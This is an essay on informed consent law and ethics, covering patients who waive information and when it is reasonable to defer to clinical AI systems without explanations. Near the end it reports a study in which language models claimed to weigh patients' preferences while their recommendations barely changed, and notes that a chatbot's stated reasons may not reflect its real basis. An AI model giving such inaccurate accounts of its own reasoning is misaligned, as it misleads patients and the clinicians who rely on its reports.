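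The same report quotes Steve Johnson, a risk manager at a Georgia hospital group, who thought a doctor should never suggest a waiver. He wanted the patient's notes to show that the patient had requested it and understood what it meant, and he proposed requiring doctors to get the form from the risk manager. He was especially wary of waivers for cutting-edge procedures, because a jury might suspect the doctor had wanted to hide the risks. A jury could be just as suspicious if a doctor obtained a waiver while using an AI system new to the hospital.

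Jurisdictions differ most on the form a waiver must take. Georgia requires it to be in writing, Germany requires it to be express, and Britain requires the patient to make the wish clear. The text of New York's law does not require writing. A written request is easier to prove, which helps doctors because they must justify their silence, but Mullen's case suggests that a note of what the patient said may be better evidence than a form.

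A patient should also know what kind of information he is declining and why people usually want it. The fullest advice on this is in *Decision making and consent* (2020), guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK. Under this guidance, a doctor should try to find out why the patient does not want to be involved. He may be anxious, or overwhelmed by what he has already heard, and may only need more time.

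The GMC also sets a minimum. A patient who has chosen a treatment but does not want to discuss it still needs to know some basic things, such as whether it is invasive, how much pain to expect, how to prepare, and whether there is any risk of serious harm. If he refuses to hear even this, the doctor has to judge whether his consent is valid. It is more likely to be valid if the treatment is well established for his condition and there is reason to think he would rather have it than do nothing. This is stricter than *Montgomery*, which lets a doctor leave out all the risks if the patient does not want to discuss them. A British doctor who relied on *Montgomery* alone might avoid liability but still fall short of the GMC's guidance.

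American law also has a minimum, which comes from the law of battery, or unauthorized touching. Mosk reserved battery for doctors who perform an operation the patient did not agree to. One of his examples was a Minnesota man who consented to prostate surgery without knowing that the surgeon would tie off his sperm ducts. In *Roberts v. Connell*, the Georgia Court of Appeals separated "basic" consent, which prevents a medical touching from being a battery, from "informed" consent. A Georgia waiver can remove the need for informed consent, but presumably not for basic consent. Cohen's patient could decline every statistic about incontinence, but he would still have to know that the surgeon would remove his prostate. He would not have to know how his doctor arrived at her recommendation, which neither the law of battery nor the GMC's minimum covers.

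The American statutes do not mention withdrawing a waiver. The GMC tells doctors to let patients know that they can change their minds at any time, and to review the decision immediately before treatment. This guidance is about decisions on treatment, but it would be odd to let a patient change his mind about having an operation but not about hearing the details. If he asks about a risk after saying he did not want to know, he has presumably ended the waiver, at least for that risk. Lord Bridge said in *Sidaway* that a doctor must answer such questions "both truthfully and as fully as the questioner requires". American courts disagree about what a patient can sue for when the doctor lies. Ginsberg reports that when surgeons misstated their experience or credentials, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed a claim for misrepresentation but not one for lack of informed consent, and New Jersey's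 did the opposite.

### Privilege, emergency, delegation and release

A doctor may also withhold information under therapeutic privilege, but in that case the doctor decides, and the patient may want very much to know. The D.C. Circuit accepted the privilege where the truth would make a patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or might cause psychological harm. It kept the privilege narrow because a broader one "might devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thinks is needed. The UK Supreme Court took the same position when it held that Montgomery's obstetrician could not rely on the privilege, since she had kept quiet to prevent requests for caesareans. Under the GMC's guidance, the "serious harm" that justifies withholding information must be more than the patient becoming upset or choosing something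 else.

Suppose the doctor in version C kept quiet about the AI system because she thought the man distrusted computers and would turn down an operation he needed. The courts have ruled out that motive, even if she was right about him. She could rely on the privilege only if hearing about the system would itself harm him, as it might harm a patient with paranoid delusions about machines.

Emergencies are different because an unconscious patient cannot decide anything. If delay would be dangerous, the doctor may treat him without consent, although the D.C. Circuit said she should try to reach a relative if there is time. The GMC tells doctors to presume that a conscious patient can decide, even in an emergency. Once an unconscious patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must tell him what she did and why. If she had followed an AI system's advice, she would find it hard to explain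 her reasons honestly without mentioning it.

A patient who delegates gives up the decision as well as the information. A patient who says "I'll have the surgery, but spare me the reasons" is waiving information, while one who says "do whatever you think best" is trying to delegate. According to the GMC, nobody else can make a decision for an adult who has the capacity to make it, and a doctor should explain this to a patient who asks the doctor to decide. Georgia's statute allows delegation in one narrow situation, where a patient agrees in advance to let the doctor decide about a procedure if the need for it was unforeseen.

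A patient who waives information can still sue over bad treatment. Mullen also alleged that the surgeon had botched her operation, and her lawsuit continued after she lost the consent claim. If the doctor in version A had relied on a system that no competent doctor would have trusted, the man's refusal to hear its reasons would not excuse her. She might argue that he could have caught the system's error himself, such as a wrong tumour size, but it was her job to check that.

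### Declining to hear an AI system's reasons

Courts and legislatures wrote all of these rules for information about treatments. Extending them to the reasons behind an AI system's output is an analogy that a court could reject.

The analogy is closest in Britain, where doctors already owe patients some reasons. The UK Supreme Court has described doctors as responsible for explaining why they consider one treatment medically preferable to the others. The GMC says that a doctor who recommends an option "must explain" her reasons, and it uses "must" only for legal and ethical duties. If Cohen's patient lived in Britain, his doctor would have to tell him why she recommended surgery, and if the main reason was the system's output, an honest answer would mention it. That makes her silence in version C harder to defend as a purely professional matter. It is less clear whether she would also have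 to explain why the system recommended surgery, or could just say that it had a good record with men like him. If she did have to explain the system's recommendation, he could decline the explanation, and version A would be a true waiver.

In the United States, doctors probably do not have to tell patients the reasons for a recommendation. Neither the D.C. Circuit's list of what doctors must disclose nor Georgia's includes them. So a doctor does not need a patient's permission to leave the reasons out, and a patient who declines to hear them does not need to do so in writing.

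Version A meets most of the conditions, whichever country the man is in. He is competent, he answers in plain words, and he already knows about the operation and its risks. The doctor raised the subject, but she offered him information and he turned it down. That is very different from offering him a waiver, as Mullen's surgeon accidentally did.

But he declined only to hear why the system recommended surgery for him. He said nothing about how often it is wrong or what it was designed to achieve. The system's aim alone could change his mind, and he might not have realized that an explanation of "why" could include it. The doctor's safest course is to treat his refusal as covering only the explanation she offered, and to tell him any other material information about the system.

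Her offer to explain the recommendation would also be misleading if the system were opaque, because he might trust the recommendation more if he believed somebody could explain it. The GMC requires doctors to be clear about the limits of their knowledge, which she could do by saying that the system has done well on patients like him but that she cannot tell him why it recommended surgery. He could then decide whether this bothered him, which is a different decision from declining an explanation.

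In version C, the man cannot have waived information about the system, because he does not know that one was involved. The result is less obvious if he had told his doctor at the start that he trusted her and did not want any details. New York's statute refers broadly to "the matters to which he would be entitled to be informed", which might include the use of AI if he were entitled to know about it. But he would have said this assuming that he was trusting her own judgment. It seems wrong to apply his words to a fact that would have undermined his reason for saying them, although a court that read the statute literally might do so.

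Hospitals may be tempted to avoid these uncertainties by having every new patient sign a printed clause declining explanations of any automated tools used in his care. The clause would be in writing, as Georgia requires, but the patient would not have thought of it himself, and he would be signing before anyone knew which tools his doctors would use or what the tools would recommend.

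## Whether a choice made without the information can be autonomous

A waiver can protect a doctor in court without making the patient's choice autonomous. By the 1980s, philosophers were arguing about whether such a choice can be autonomous, at first over medical treatment and later over clinical trials and genetic tests. Some think that a person who refuses information cannot then choose autonomously, because autonomy requires understanding. Others think that people can decide autonomously how much to know, and that doctors should respect that decision like any other.

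### The argument against waiver

The basic argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is autonomous only if the person making it understands the information material to it.
2. A patient who waives material information does not understand it.
3. So a patient who waives material information and then agrees to treatment has not chosen the treatment autonomously.

According to the summary on PhilArchive, D. E. Ost went further in *The 'Right' Not to Know* (1984), rejecting a common view in medical ethics that the right to be informed entailed a right not to be informed. Ost argued that rights rest on autonomy, and that patients cannot decide rationally without the relevant information. A right to refuse it would therefore be a right to avoid acting as an autonomous agent, and Ost thought no such right could exist.

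John Harris and Kirsty Keywood defended a milder position in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001), the article that Dryla criticizes in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia* (2012). They deny that anyone has a right to remain ignorant, in the sense of an entitlement that overrides competing claims. They think doctors need not force information on people who don't want it, but the wish not to know should be weighed on equal terms with the interests of others. Harris and Keywood also distinguish liberty from autonomy. On their view, a patient who covers his ears is exercising liberty by doing as he pleases, but he isn't autonomous, because governing his own life requires information.

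Smith reports in *The Vagaries of Informed Consent* (2004) that Terrance McConnell considers a waiver of information valid only if it is voluntary and informed, and that he therefore thinks doctors have no obligation to comply when a patient asks not to be told.

The first premise is too strong if it requires a patient to understand all the material information. Beauchamp and Childress require only substantial understanding, and a patient who knows what the surgeon will do, the main risks and the alternatives might have that even if he declines much of the remaining information. The basic argument therefore applies to a patient who declines nearly everything, but not to one who declines a detail.

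The second premise depends on what understanding is. Bair points out in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (2026) that hospitals treat understanding as a private mental state that patients acquire by receiving information. If it is closer to an ability, such as saying what one is choosing and why, a patient who declines to hear some facts may not lose much of it.

Ost's further step also has a gap. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, accepts that patients may sometimes have an obligation to know, for instance when their ignorance would cost a public health service money. But Davies argues that they can still have a right not to know, because the right is a claim against medical professionals, and people can exercise a right in ways that violate their obligations. The same argument seems to work against Ost, because even if patients have a responsibility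 to inform themselves, it doesn't follow that a doctor may enforce it.

Other writers doubt that patients have a right to refuse information. *From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) treats the wish not to know a genetic finding as a preference, which doctors should weigh along with other considerations. Berkman thinks doctors should return high-value genetic information by default, without asking whether the patient would prefer not to know. Both views are about genetic findings, which can also matter to a patient's relatives, whereas a patient who declines the details of his own operation puts hardly anyone but himself at risk.

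### Choosing not to know

Defenders of waivers point out that the patient first decides not to hear something and then decides about treatment. The basic argument concerns only the decision about treatment. His decision not to hear looks autonomous, and it would be odd to override it in the name of autonomy. The complaint against paternalistic doctors was that they decided what patients should know, and a doctor who insists on telling a patient everything is also deciding that for him.

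This reply is strongest for genetic tests. A woman might agree to a test for breast cancer risk, knowing exactly what it could reveal, and then ask her doctor not to tell her the result. She gave informed consent to the test, and nobody will treat her on the basis of her ignorance. Suppose instead that the test would show whether a drug is dangerous for her, and that she refuses the test but wants the drug. Her ignorance now affects her treatment, and a doctor who prescribed the drug might be acting negligently. A patient who declines to hear the risks of an operation is more like the woman in this second case.

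An autonomous choice doesn't always make the choices that follow from it autonomous. A man who autonomously decides to get drunk has not autonomously agreed to whatever he signs while drunk. A patient who waives information has a stronger claim to autonomy, because he can still think clearly and knows there are things he hasn't heard. How much stronger depends on what he thinks he is missing.

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty gives an example in which Taylor asks to surprise Cameron by doing something to Cameron unannounced, and Cameron agrees. Dougherty treats this as a waiver, since Cameron has given up the right to be told what Taylor will do. If Taylor then punches Cameron, Cameron will admit that it was a surprise but can reasonably say that the agreement did not cover a punch. Cameron had a rough range of things in mind and agreed only to those.

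It also helps if the patient can change his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent* suggests that a request like "spare me the details unless I ask" is fairly consistent with autonomy. Some other rights may be impossible to waive, such as a research participant's right to leave a trial. According to the entry, ethicists still need a theory to distinguish rights that can be waived from those that can't.

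### Negatively informed consent

Kihlbom, in *Autonomy and negatively informed consent* (2008), attacks the first premise by asking which beliefs an autonomous choice requires. Someone who takes painkillers for a severe headache needs good grounds for a positive belief, that the pills will relieve it, and for a negative belief, that they carry no significant risk of side effects. He doesn't need any belief about how they work in his brain. Kihlbom thinks patients can sometimes consent to medical treatment in much the same way, and calls this negatively informed consent.

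Shaw (2009) quotes the conditions in *Prescribing placebos ethically*. The patient must be competent and able to understand the information. He must know what the treatment is for, that it is voluntary, and that he can withdraw his consent or hear more. He must also have well-founded beliefs that the doctor will choose the treatment that best promotes his values and that he would be willing to run its risks. He must then explicitly consent and explicitly decline more information.

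The beliefs about the doctor matter most. A man facing major surgery cannot reasonably believe that it carries no significant risk, so he has to believe that someone who knows what he cares about has weighed the risks for him. The doctor must therefore learn a lot about the patient, even though the patient learns little about the treatment. Kihlbom accepts that this would take particularly skilled doctors, and thinks it best suited to long-term treatment by a doctor who knows the patient well. Shaw is sympathetic but suggests that in most settings it might need "a telepathic doctor and a very trusting patient". Shaw notes that the GMC considered a similar model for its 2008 guidance and rejected it.

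Shaw would use negatively informed consent for placebos. Suppose a drug for irritable bowel relieves symptoms in 35% of patients, the same share as a placebo. Being frank with the patient may make either treatment less effective, because part of the benefit arises because the patient expects it to work. Shaw suggests that the doctor could tell the patient that the pill has no side effects but works less well the more the doctor says about it. A patient who accepts knows that the doctor is withholding information, and roughly why.

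Shaw also defends a simpler version, in which the doctor just offers a pill that will hopefully help. This version is harder to accept, because most patients would assume that the pill contained a drug. Such a patient may have chosen to go without some information, but he didn't choose this false belief and doesn't know that he has it.

The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics describes a related argument, from an article in the journal *Bioethics*, that consent based on trust supports autonomy as much as consent based on information does. This is plausible when the trust is well placed, but a patient who trusts a careless doctor is no better protected than one who never read the consent form.

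### Patients who want the facts but not the decision

Other critics start from what patients want. Carl Schneider's *The Practice of Autonomy* (1998) describes consent procedures as "mandatory autonomy", because they press people to make decisions they would rather leave to a doctor. People often decide badly, and Schneider observes that passing a hard choice to someone else can be a relief.

The best-known figures come from a national US survey of 2,765 people (ENTtoday, 2006), which Wendy Levinson and colleagues published in 2005. *Patient preferences for participating in clinical decisionmaking vary*, a summary of the results, reports that 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions. Yet 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor, so at least 48% wanted both. The survey also found that 44% preferred to rely on doctors for medical knowledge rather than look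 for it themselves.

These numbers support delegating decisions more than they support waiving information. Almost everyone wanted to hear the options, and someone who relies on a doctor for knowledge may still want the doctor to share it. Manson's *Why do patients want information if not to take part* reports that reviews of other studies have found the same pattern. Most patients say they want detailed information, and far fewer say they want to take part in the decision. Manson warns that many studies use hypothetical scenarios, and that people who are actually ill may answer differently.

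Manson lists purposes of information other than helping people decide, and these make the pattern less puzzling. A patient may need to know how long she will be in hospital so that she can arrange care for her cat. She may want to prepare herself emotionally, or to understand the reasons for what will happen to her even though she doesn't want to weigh them. Explaining things also shows the patient respect and gives her some evidence that the doctor is honest and competent. So a patient who declines an explanation may be giving up more than help with the decision, including a chance to check whether the doctor is competent.

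Gordon, in *Multiculturalism in Medical Decisionmaking* (1996), proposes "informed waiver" as a compromise for patients who would rather not decide in the way Western medicine expects. Gordon argues that the emphasis on autonomy, rooted in Western ideas of self-government, can undermine a patient's ability to limit her own role. In Levinson's survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than others to prefer that doctors make the decisions. But a doctor who guessed a patient's wishes from her ethnicity would often be wrong and would be making the choice for her. The doctor has to ask each patient, so the patient must know enough to answer.

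### Must one know what one is declining?

Both Gordon and McConnell want waivers to be informed, and this leads to a regress. If a patient must know the information to decline it, he can never decline anything, because he will already have heard it. Suppose he only has to know something about the information, such as that it concerns risks. He might want to decline that too, and then he would need to know something about what he was declining, and so on. The regress stops only if there is some minimum that a patient must know and cannot waive.

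A natural proposal is that he must know what kind of information it is and roughly what is at stake. Dougherty defends something similar for patients who try to understand a risk and fail. A patient can know that an operation might turn out badly, how likely that is and how bad it would be, without knowing what the bad outcomes are. Dougherty thinks that this can be enough for him to take responsibility for his ignorance, although one might think that nobody can accept a risk without grasping it. For example, a novice scuba diver who doesn't realize that deep water puts divers under pressure can't knowingly accept the dangers of pressure.

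Suppose a woman is about to have a hernia repaired. Her surgeon tells her that a few patients in a hundred have some lasting discomfort and that anything worse is very rare, and he offers to go through the details. She says she would rather not hear them. Afterwards she has a numb patch near the scar, which nobody had mentioned as a risk. Her waiver still seems valid, because she knew that something about this serious could happen and chose not to hear more.

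Now suppose the patient is a singer having thyroid surgery. The surgeon tells her, accurately, that lasting complications are unlikely and rarely dangerous. She imagines a scar and declines the details. The operation damages a nerve, and although she can still talk normally, she can no longer sing professionally. She knew what kind of information she was declining, and the surgeon's description of the stakes would have been fair for most people. But for her the risk was grave, and she had no reason to expect it.

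The proposal therefore has to measure the stakes by the patient's own values. The surgeon could ask her what she does for a living and what she would most hate to lose. But then he would have to tell her that one of the risks could matter greatly to her. She would probably guess which one, so some patients cannot validly waive the information and still avoid learning it.

### Separating what doctors must say from what patients must understand

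The dispute so far assumes that doctors must disclose information because patients have to understand it. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich call this the standard view and reject it in their *Informed Consent* (2021). They were partly responding to evidence that many people in clinical trials don't understand what researchers have told them. In one study of US cancer patients in trials, 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent required understanding everything researchers must disclose, much ordinary research would be a serious wrong.

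Their main argument compares two researchers testing a drug that has risks A, B, C and D. The first researcher, through no fault of her own, knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. The second also knows about C but conceals it and says exactly what the first one says. Each volunteer understands everything he hears and agrees to take the drug.

The two volunteers know exactly the same things, yet only the first seems to have given valid consent, so the difference must lie in what the second researcher did. Bromwich and Millum (2013) call this fraudulent disclosure, in which the researcher takes control of the volunteer's decision by withholding a fact that she has reason to think relevant. She need not mean any harm. Researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital injected patients with cancer cells without telling them the cells were cancerous,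 because they believed it was better for the patients not to know.

The requirement for understanding is much weaker. Millum and Bromwich, who developed this account in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), hold that a person must understand that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she is asking about the traffic, his "yes" is not consent. But a car owner can let a friend borrow the car for an hour without knowing why the friend wants it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand the risks or purposes.

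Waivers are easy to accept on this view, because a doctor who offers information and accepts the patient's refusal has not withheld it. The view may make waivers too easy to accept. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that will put a device in his brain. Billy has probably missed the risks, but his consent may still be valid because he knows that surgeons will open his skull. Millum and Bromwich agree that enrolling him could still be wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty grows stronger as the stakes rise.

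Dougherty also separates disclosure from understanding but requires more understanding. In one of his examples, mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a collapsed shelter, and a medic who shares no language with him can move him at a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could instead wait for engineers, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses further and kills the refugee, or prop it up with a beam that would crush the refugee's foot. The medic's gestures convey only the option of moving him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible to inform him and has breached no duty. Yet Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternatives. The medic has to act in the refugee's best interests instead.

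Someone can also breach a duty to disclose without invalidating another person's consent. For example, a politician illegally conceals a donation, and a neighbour who would have objected to the donor invites the politician to dinner. The politician has breached a duty but is not trespassing in the neighbour's house, because the duty exists to let the public see who funds politicians, not to help people choose their dinner guests. By contrast, if a doctor breaches a duty to help a patient decide, and the patient consents because of that breach, Dougherty holds that the consent is invalid.

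Millum and Bromwich could reply that the refugee's consent is valid but that the medic still has a duty of care. The medic might act the same way on either account. But Dougherty's account fits the case better, because a thumbs-up from someone who has no idea that he might be paralysed does little to justify moving him. Dougherty's account also limits waivers. A patient can take responsibility for not knowing the details only if he knows that the major risks and the alternatives exist, and roughly how large the risks are.

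Both accounts conflict with proposals to make doctors responsible for what patients understand. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that the law should put less weight on technical disclosure and require doctors to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, partly because the current process is unequal. This would help patients who are too confused or intimidated to ask questions. It is less clear what a doctor with this duty should do when a patient knows there is more to hear and doesn't want to hear it.

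### What each position implies for version A

The man with prostate cancer in version A declined only to hear why the system recommended surgery. Ost would say he had no right to decline if the system's reasons were relevant to his choice. Harris and Keywood would let him refuse to listen but would not call his refusal an exercise of autonomy. These verdicts seem too harsh for someone who already knows what the surgeon will do and what his alternatives are. Those who defend choosing not to know would say he made an autonomous decision about a fairly narrow matter, and Schneider would presumably see no point in making a man with cancer listen to an explanation of the software.

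McConnell and Gordon would ask whether he knew enough about what he was declining. He knew he was declining an explanation of the recommendation, but if the system's aim did not match his own, he may have misjudged the stakes, as the singer did. His doctor can reduce this risk by finding out what matters to him before she accepts his refusal.

On Kihlbom's account, the patient has more medical information than he needs, but he also needs a well-founded belief that the recommendation suits his values. He has good grounds for that belief if his doctor asked about his values and checked the system's output against his answers. If she only passed the output on, nobody may have considered his values, and his consent then depends on whether he had good reason to trust the system.

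Millum and Bromwich consider his consent valid as long as the doctor isn't withholding something she knows and has reason to think he would care about, such as a poor record with men of his age. If the system is opaque, she does nothing wrong by failing to pass on reasons that nobody knows, just as the first researcher did nothing wrong by failing to mention risk C. But if she offered an explanation knowing she could not give it, her offer could invalidate his consent, provided he would have refused the surgery had he known she could not give it.

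The answer about the operation is the same on Dougherty's account, since the patient knows its main risks and the alternative. But he also faces the risk that the recommendation is wrong for him. He can accept that risk without knowing why the system chose surgery, if he has a rough idea of how often it is wrong and how bad a mistake could be for him.

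## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI system

A patient can consent autonomously to a treatment and still be unwise to trust the advice behind it. Philosophers who study expert authority ask when such trust is reasonable, and they disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once someone better informed has answered. The debate began with human authorities, but it applies directly to people who accept an AI system's recommendation without asking why.

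### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

On the pre-emption view, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to beliefs. Suppose a man has read about his cancer and thinks surveillance would be better, but a reliable authority recommends surgery. On this view, he should set his reading aside and believe that surgery is better, rather than treat the recommendation as one strong reason to weigh against his reading.

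The main argument for this view is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to Raz and Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, compromising between its view and yours risks making you right less often than agreeing with it would. Suppose a system picks the better of two treatments in 92 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone picks it in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 25 cases, and the system will be right in about 18 of them. If the doctor can't tell which 18, she does best by siding with the system every time.

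If this is right, a person who doesn't ask why the system made its recommendation is not being careless. He needs evidence that the system is reliable, but once he has it, an explanation would not change what he ought to believe.

Lange thinks the standard objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. An authority can overlook something a layperson knows, and users of a system with an impressive record may assume it has already considered everything they know. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority, and an AI system shows none of the hesitation that might reveal that a human authority is unreliable. This second objection fits a system that produces a score better than a chatbot, which may contradict itself in front of the user. Finally, a doctor who discards her own reasons in favour of an unexplained output has only that output to base her belief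 on.

Lange defends a total-evidence view instead, on which an AI output is one reason to weigh along with others. In practice this is closer to pre-emption than it sounds, because users should still defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage. They should not defer by default when the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they know something relevant that the system plausibly did not take into account.

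*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a case where the two views can lead to different conclusions. A 75-year-old with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives at hospital with a small blood clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI system, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced clinician, Dr. Parker, would rather monitor the patient without treatment, and the patient is worried about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open.

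Under the pre-emption view, Parker would have to disregard what the patient said if the system were a superior authority. It seems better to follow the total-evidence view and weigh the patient's account against the recommendation, since the system may have lacked that information. A defender of pre-emption could reply that a system no better than Parker was never an authority for Parker, but the patient's account would still matter if the system were somewhat better.

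On the total-evidence view, a patient who doesn't ask why needs to know more, though he doesn't necessarily need an explanation. Suppose the man with prostate cancer takes a drug that is missing from his health record. He needs to know that the system used only the record, but not how heavily it weighed his age. It would also help him to know what kind of patients the developers tested it on, and whether his doctor independently agrees with it. Lange expects few current systems to meet the conditions for deference easily. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have gone through rigorous clinical trials and clinicians can question odd results.

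### When explanations make decisions worse

An explanation can help patients spot a mistake, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. Suppose 100 patients are choosing between surgery and surveillance, one option is right for each patient, and the system recommends the right one to 92 of them. If they all accept its advice, 92 get the right treatment.

Now suppose all the patients read explanations, which let them catch half of the 8 errors. There are only two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right treatment, and the number treated correctly rises from 92 to 96. But suppose the explanations also lead patients to reject 10% of the 92 correct recommendations, perhaps because the system's real reasons sound strange. The number then falls by 9.2 to 86.8, which is lower than the 92 who would have been treated correctly without explanations.

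The gain and the loss cancel out when patients reject 4 of the 92 correct recommendations, or about 4.3%. More generally, if a system is right in a share *a* of cases and patients catch a share *c* of its errors, explanations improve accuracy only if patients reject less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a* of the correct advice. Even patients who caught all 8 errors would do worse overall if they rejected more than 8.7% of the correct advice. If the system were right in only 75 cases, patients who caught half its errors could reject up to a sixth of the correct advice without doing worse overall. Explanations are therefore harder to justify on grounds of accuracy when the system is more accurate.

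Real choices can involve three or more treatments, so a patient who spots an error may still pick the wrong alternative. Some errors are also much worse than others, and catching four fatal ones could matter more than missing out on nine slightly better treatments. The rates here are invented, and only experiments can show how people respond to explanations.

Even a definite gain in accuracy would not guarantee that the patient's choice was autonomous. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussing it and says, in effect, "trust me, I've known you for thirty years". The doctor is right about what suits the patient, and the patient has good reason to think so. Muralidharan and colleagues still find this authoritarian, because the doctor has taken charge of a decision about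 the patient's body. They think the doctor should show how the treatment fits the patient's values.

Giving a patient an AI recommendation without an explanation is less objectionable if she asked for it that way, perhaps because she knows she tends to second-guess good advice. Another patient might want the explanation even if it made her slightly more likely to choose wrongly, because she wants to make up her own mind.

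### Deferring on facts and deferring on values

The calculation assumed that one treatment was right for each patient. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a good measure for diagnoses but applies less well to treatment recommendations. Unlike a cancer diagnosis, whether a man should risk serious side effects for a chance of a longer life depends on what he wants, so a system that is an authority on diagnosis may not be one on treatment. *How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of head and neck cancer centres in northern England, describes similar choices, in which patients may have to weigh control of the tumour against speech, swallowing and appearance.

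*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which classed cancer treatments as recommended, for consideration or not recommended. Any such ranking depends on how much weight each outcome gets. If the weights are fixed and hidden, patients receive somebody else's priorities as though they were medical facts, and McDougall warns that this could bring back paternalism. The paper proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's goals.

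Two replies to McDougall are reasonable, but neither fully answers him. The first is that a ranking is only advice, so the doctor and patient can still decide for themselves. But a patient has less reason to question a ranking if he doesn't know that it contains a value judgment. The second is that machine learning could make treatment more personal by drawing on data about many similar patients. Those data can show how surgery affected other patients, but not how much this man would mind being incontinent.

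McDougall did not oppose such systems. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), a reply to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, McDougall insisted that they offer opportunities for shared decision-making as well as risks. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021), Debrabander and Mertes suggest measuring the effect on autonomy by value-congruence, or how well the treatments patients choose match their values. Researchers already use this measure for decision aids, such as leaflets that help patients compare treatments.

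Knowing a system's goal may still not be enough. Muralidharan and colleagues describe Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An opaque system recommends palliative care. Its goal is to maximize quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that gives less weight to years in poor health. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy.

The system's aim seems to conflict with Alice's. But perhaps it recommended palliative care because chemotherapy would cause her unbearable suffering, or would not keep her alive until the birth. Either fact could change Alice's mind, but Bob can't find out whether either is the reason for the recommendation, so he can't tell whether to follow it or ignore it. An explanation could help even if the system never made a mistake by its own standard.

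Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that value-flexible AI would solve this, because milestones such as a birth are hard to program in. That is less of an obstacle for language models, since Alice could type that she wants to meet her granddaughter, but the model's advice would still have to reflect that.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added patients' preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, to one cancer case and one heart case to test whether four AI models would change their recommendations. All four models reported taking the preferences into account every time, but their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. The least responsive model's recommendations moved in the expected direction only 62.5% of the time. This was a small pilot, the models rated their own recommendations,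 and some preferences should perhaps make little difference to how a doctor treats chest pain. Even so, patients should not be reassured just because a model says it considered their values.

Doctors can misjudge patients' values too. *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, a study of metastatic pancreatic cancer, found that doctors' preferred treatments mostly matched the later wishes of patients who wanted drugs to treat the cancer, but matched much less often for patients who came to prefer supportive care alone. Part of this gap may be due to which patients were included, since doctors were unlikely to offer the decision aid to those for whom supportive care was clearly the best option.

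Doctors also disagree with one another. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and 12 language models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Most of the models had priorities within the physicians' range, so a patient who defers to one of these models on values may do no worse than with a doctor chosen at random.

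Relying on a model differs from relying on a doctor when many patients use the same model. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent when physicians disagreed. An individual doctor might be just as consistent, but patients see different doctors. If many hospitals relied on one model, its priorities would influence all their patients, and someone seeking a second opinion might unknowingly get the same model's answer again.

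Deferring on facts is therefore easier to justify than deferring on values. A patient may still deliberately hand over the value judgment. The study of head and neck cancer centres accepts this, provided the patient doesn't do it because he feels powerless or lacks information. But a patient who doesn't realize there is a value judgment has not decided to hand it over.

### How deferring to a doctor differs

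People often defer to doctors without asking for reasons, but they can consistently demand more from AI because a doctor has professional duties to the patient she is treating. Chandak and colleagues point out that society trusts clinicians to make value judgments partly because medical ethics binds them, and that there is no similar basis for trusting an algorithm. A developer may have legal duties, but it has usually never met the patient and doesn't know what he cares about.

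A doctor can also answer for her advice. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to being able to reconstruct the reasons for a treatment, which is difficult if the main reason was an opaque AI output. Lange adds that human experts share enough methods and background that others can work out roughly how they reached a conclusion, even without an explanation. The senior mentor in Cohen's example, who corrected a young doctor's diagnosis over the phone, could presumably have explained the correction the next day.

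AI systems can have an advantage over doctors on track record. Researchers can test a system on thousands of cases and report how often it is wrong for a particular group, such as men over seventy, whereas few patients know how often their own doctor is wrong. But the results apply only to the version tested, and to patients and information like those in the test. Pozzi and colleagues stress that people describe illness in their own ways, and that some of what they say may not fit the categories a system uses. Dr. Parker, by contrast, could learn about the patient's earlier trouble with blood thinners just by listening.

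Patients can question a chatbot for longer than any doctor has time for, though this isn't possible with a system that only produces a score. But the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the real basis for its advice. Doctors can be wrong about their own reasoning too, but a doctor with doubts can re-examine the patient or order a test, and may then find the mistake.

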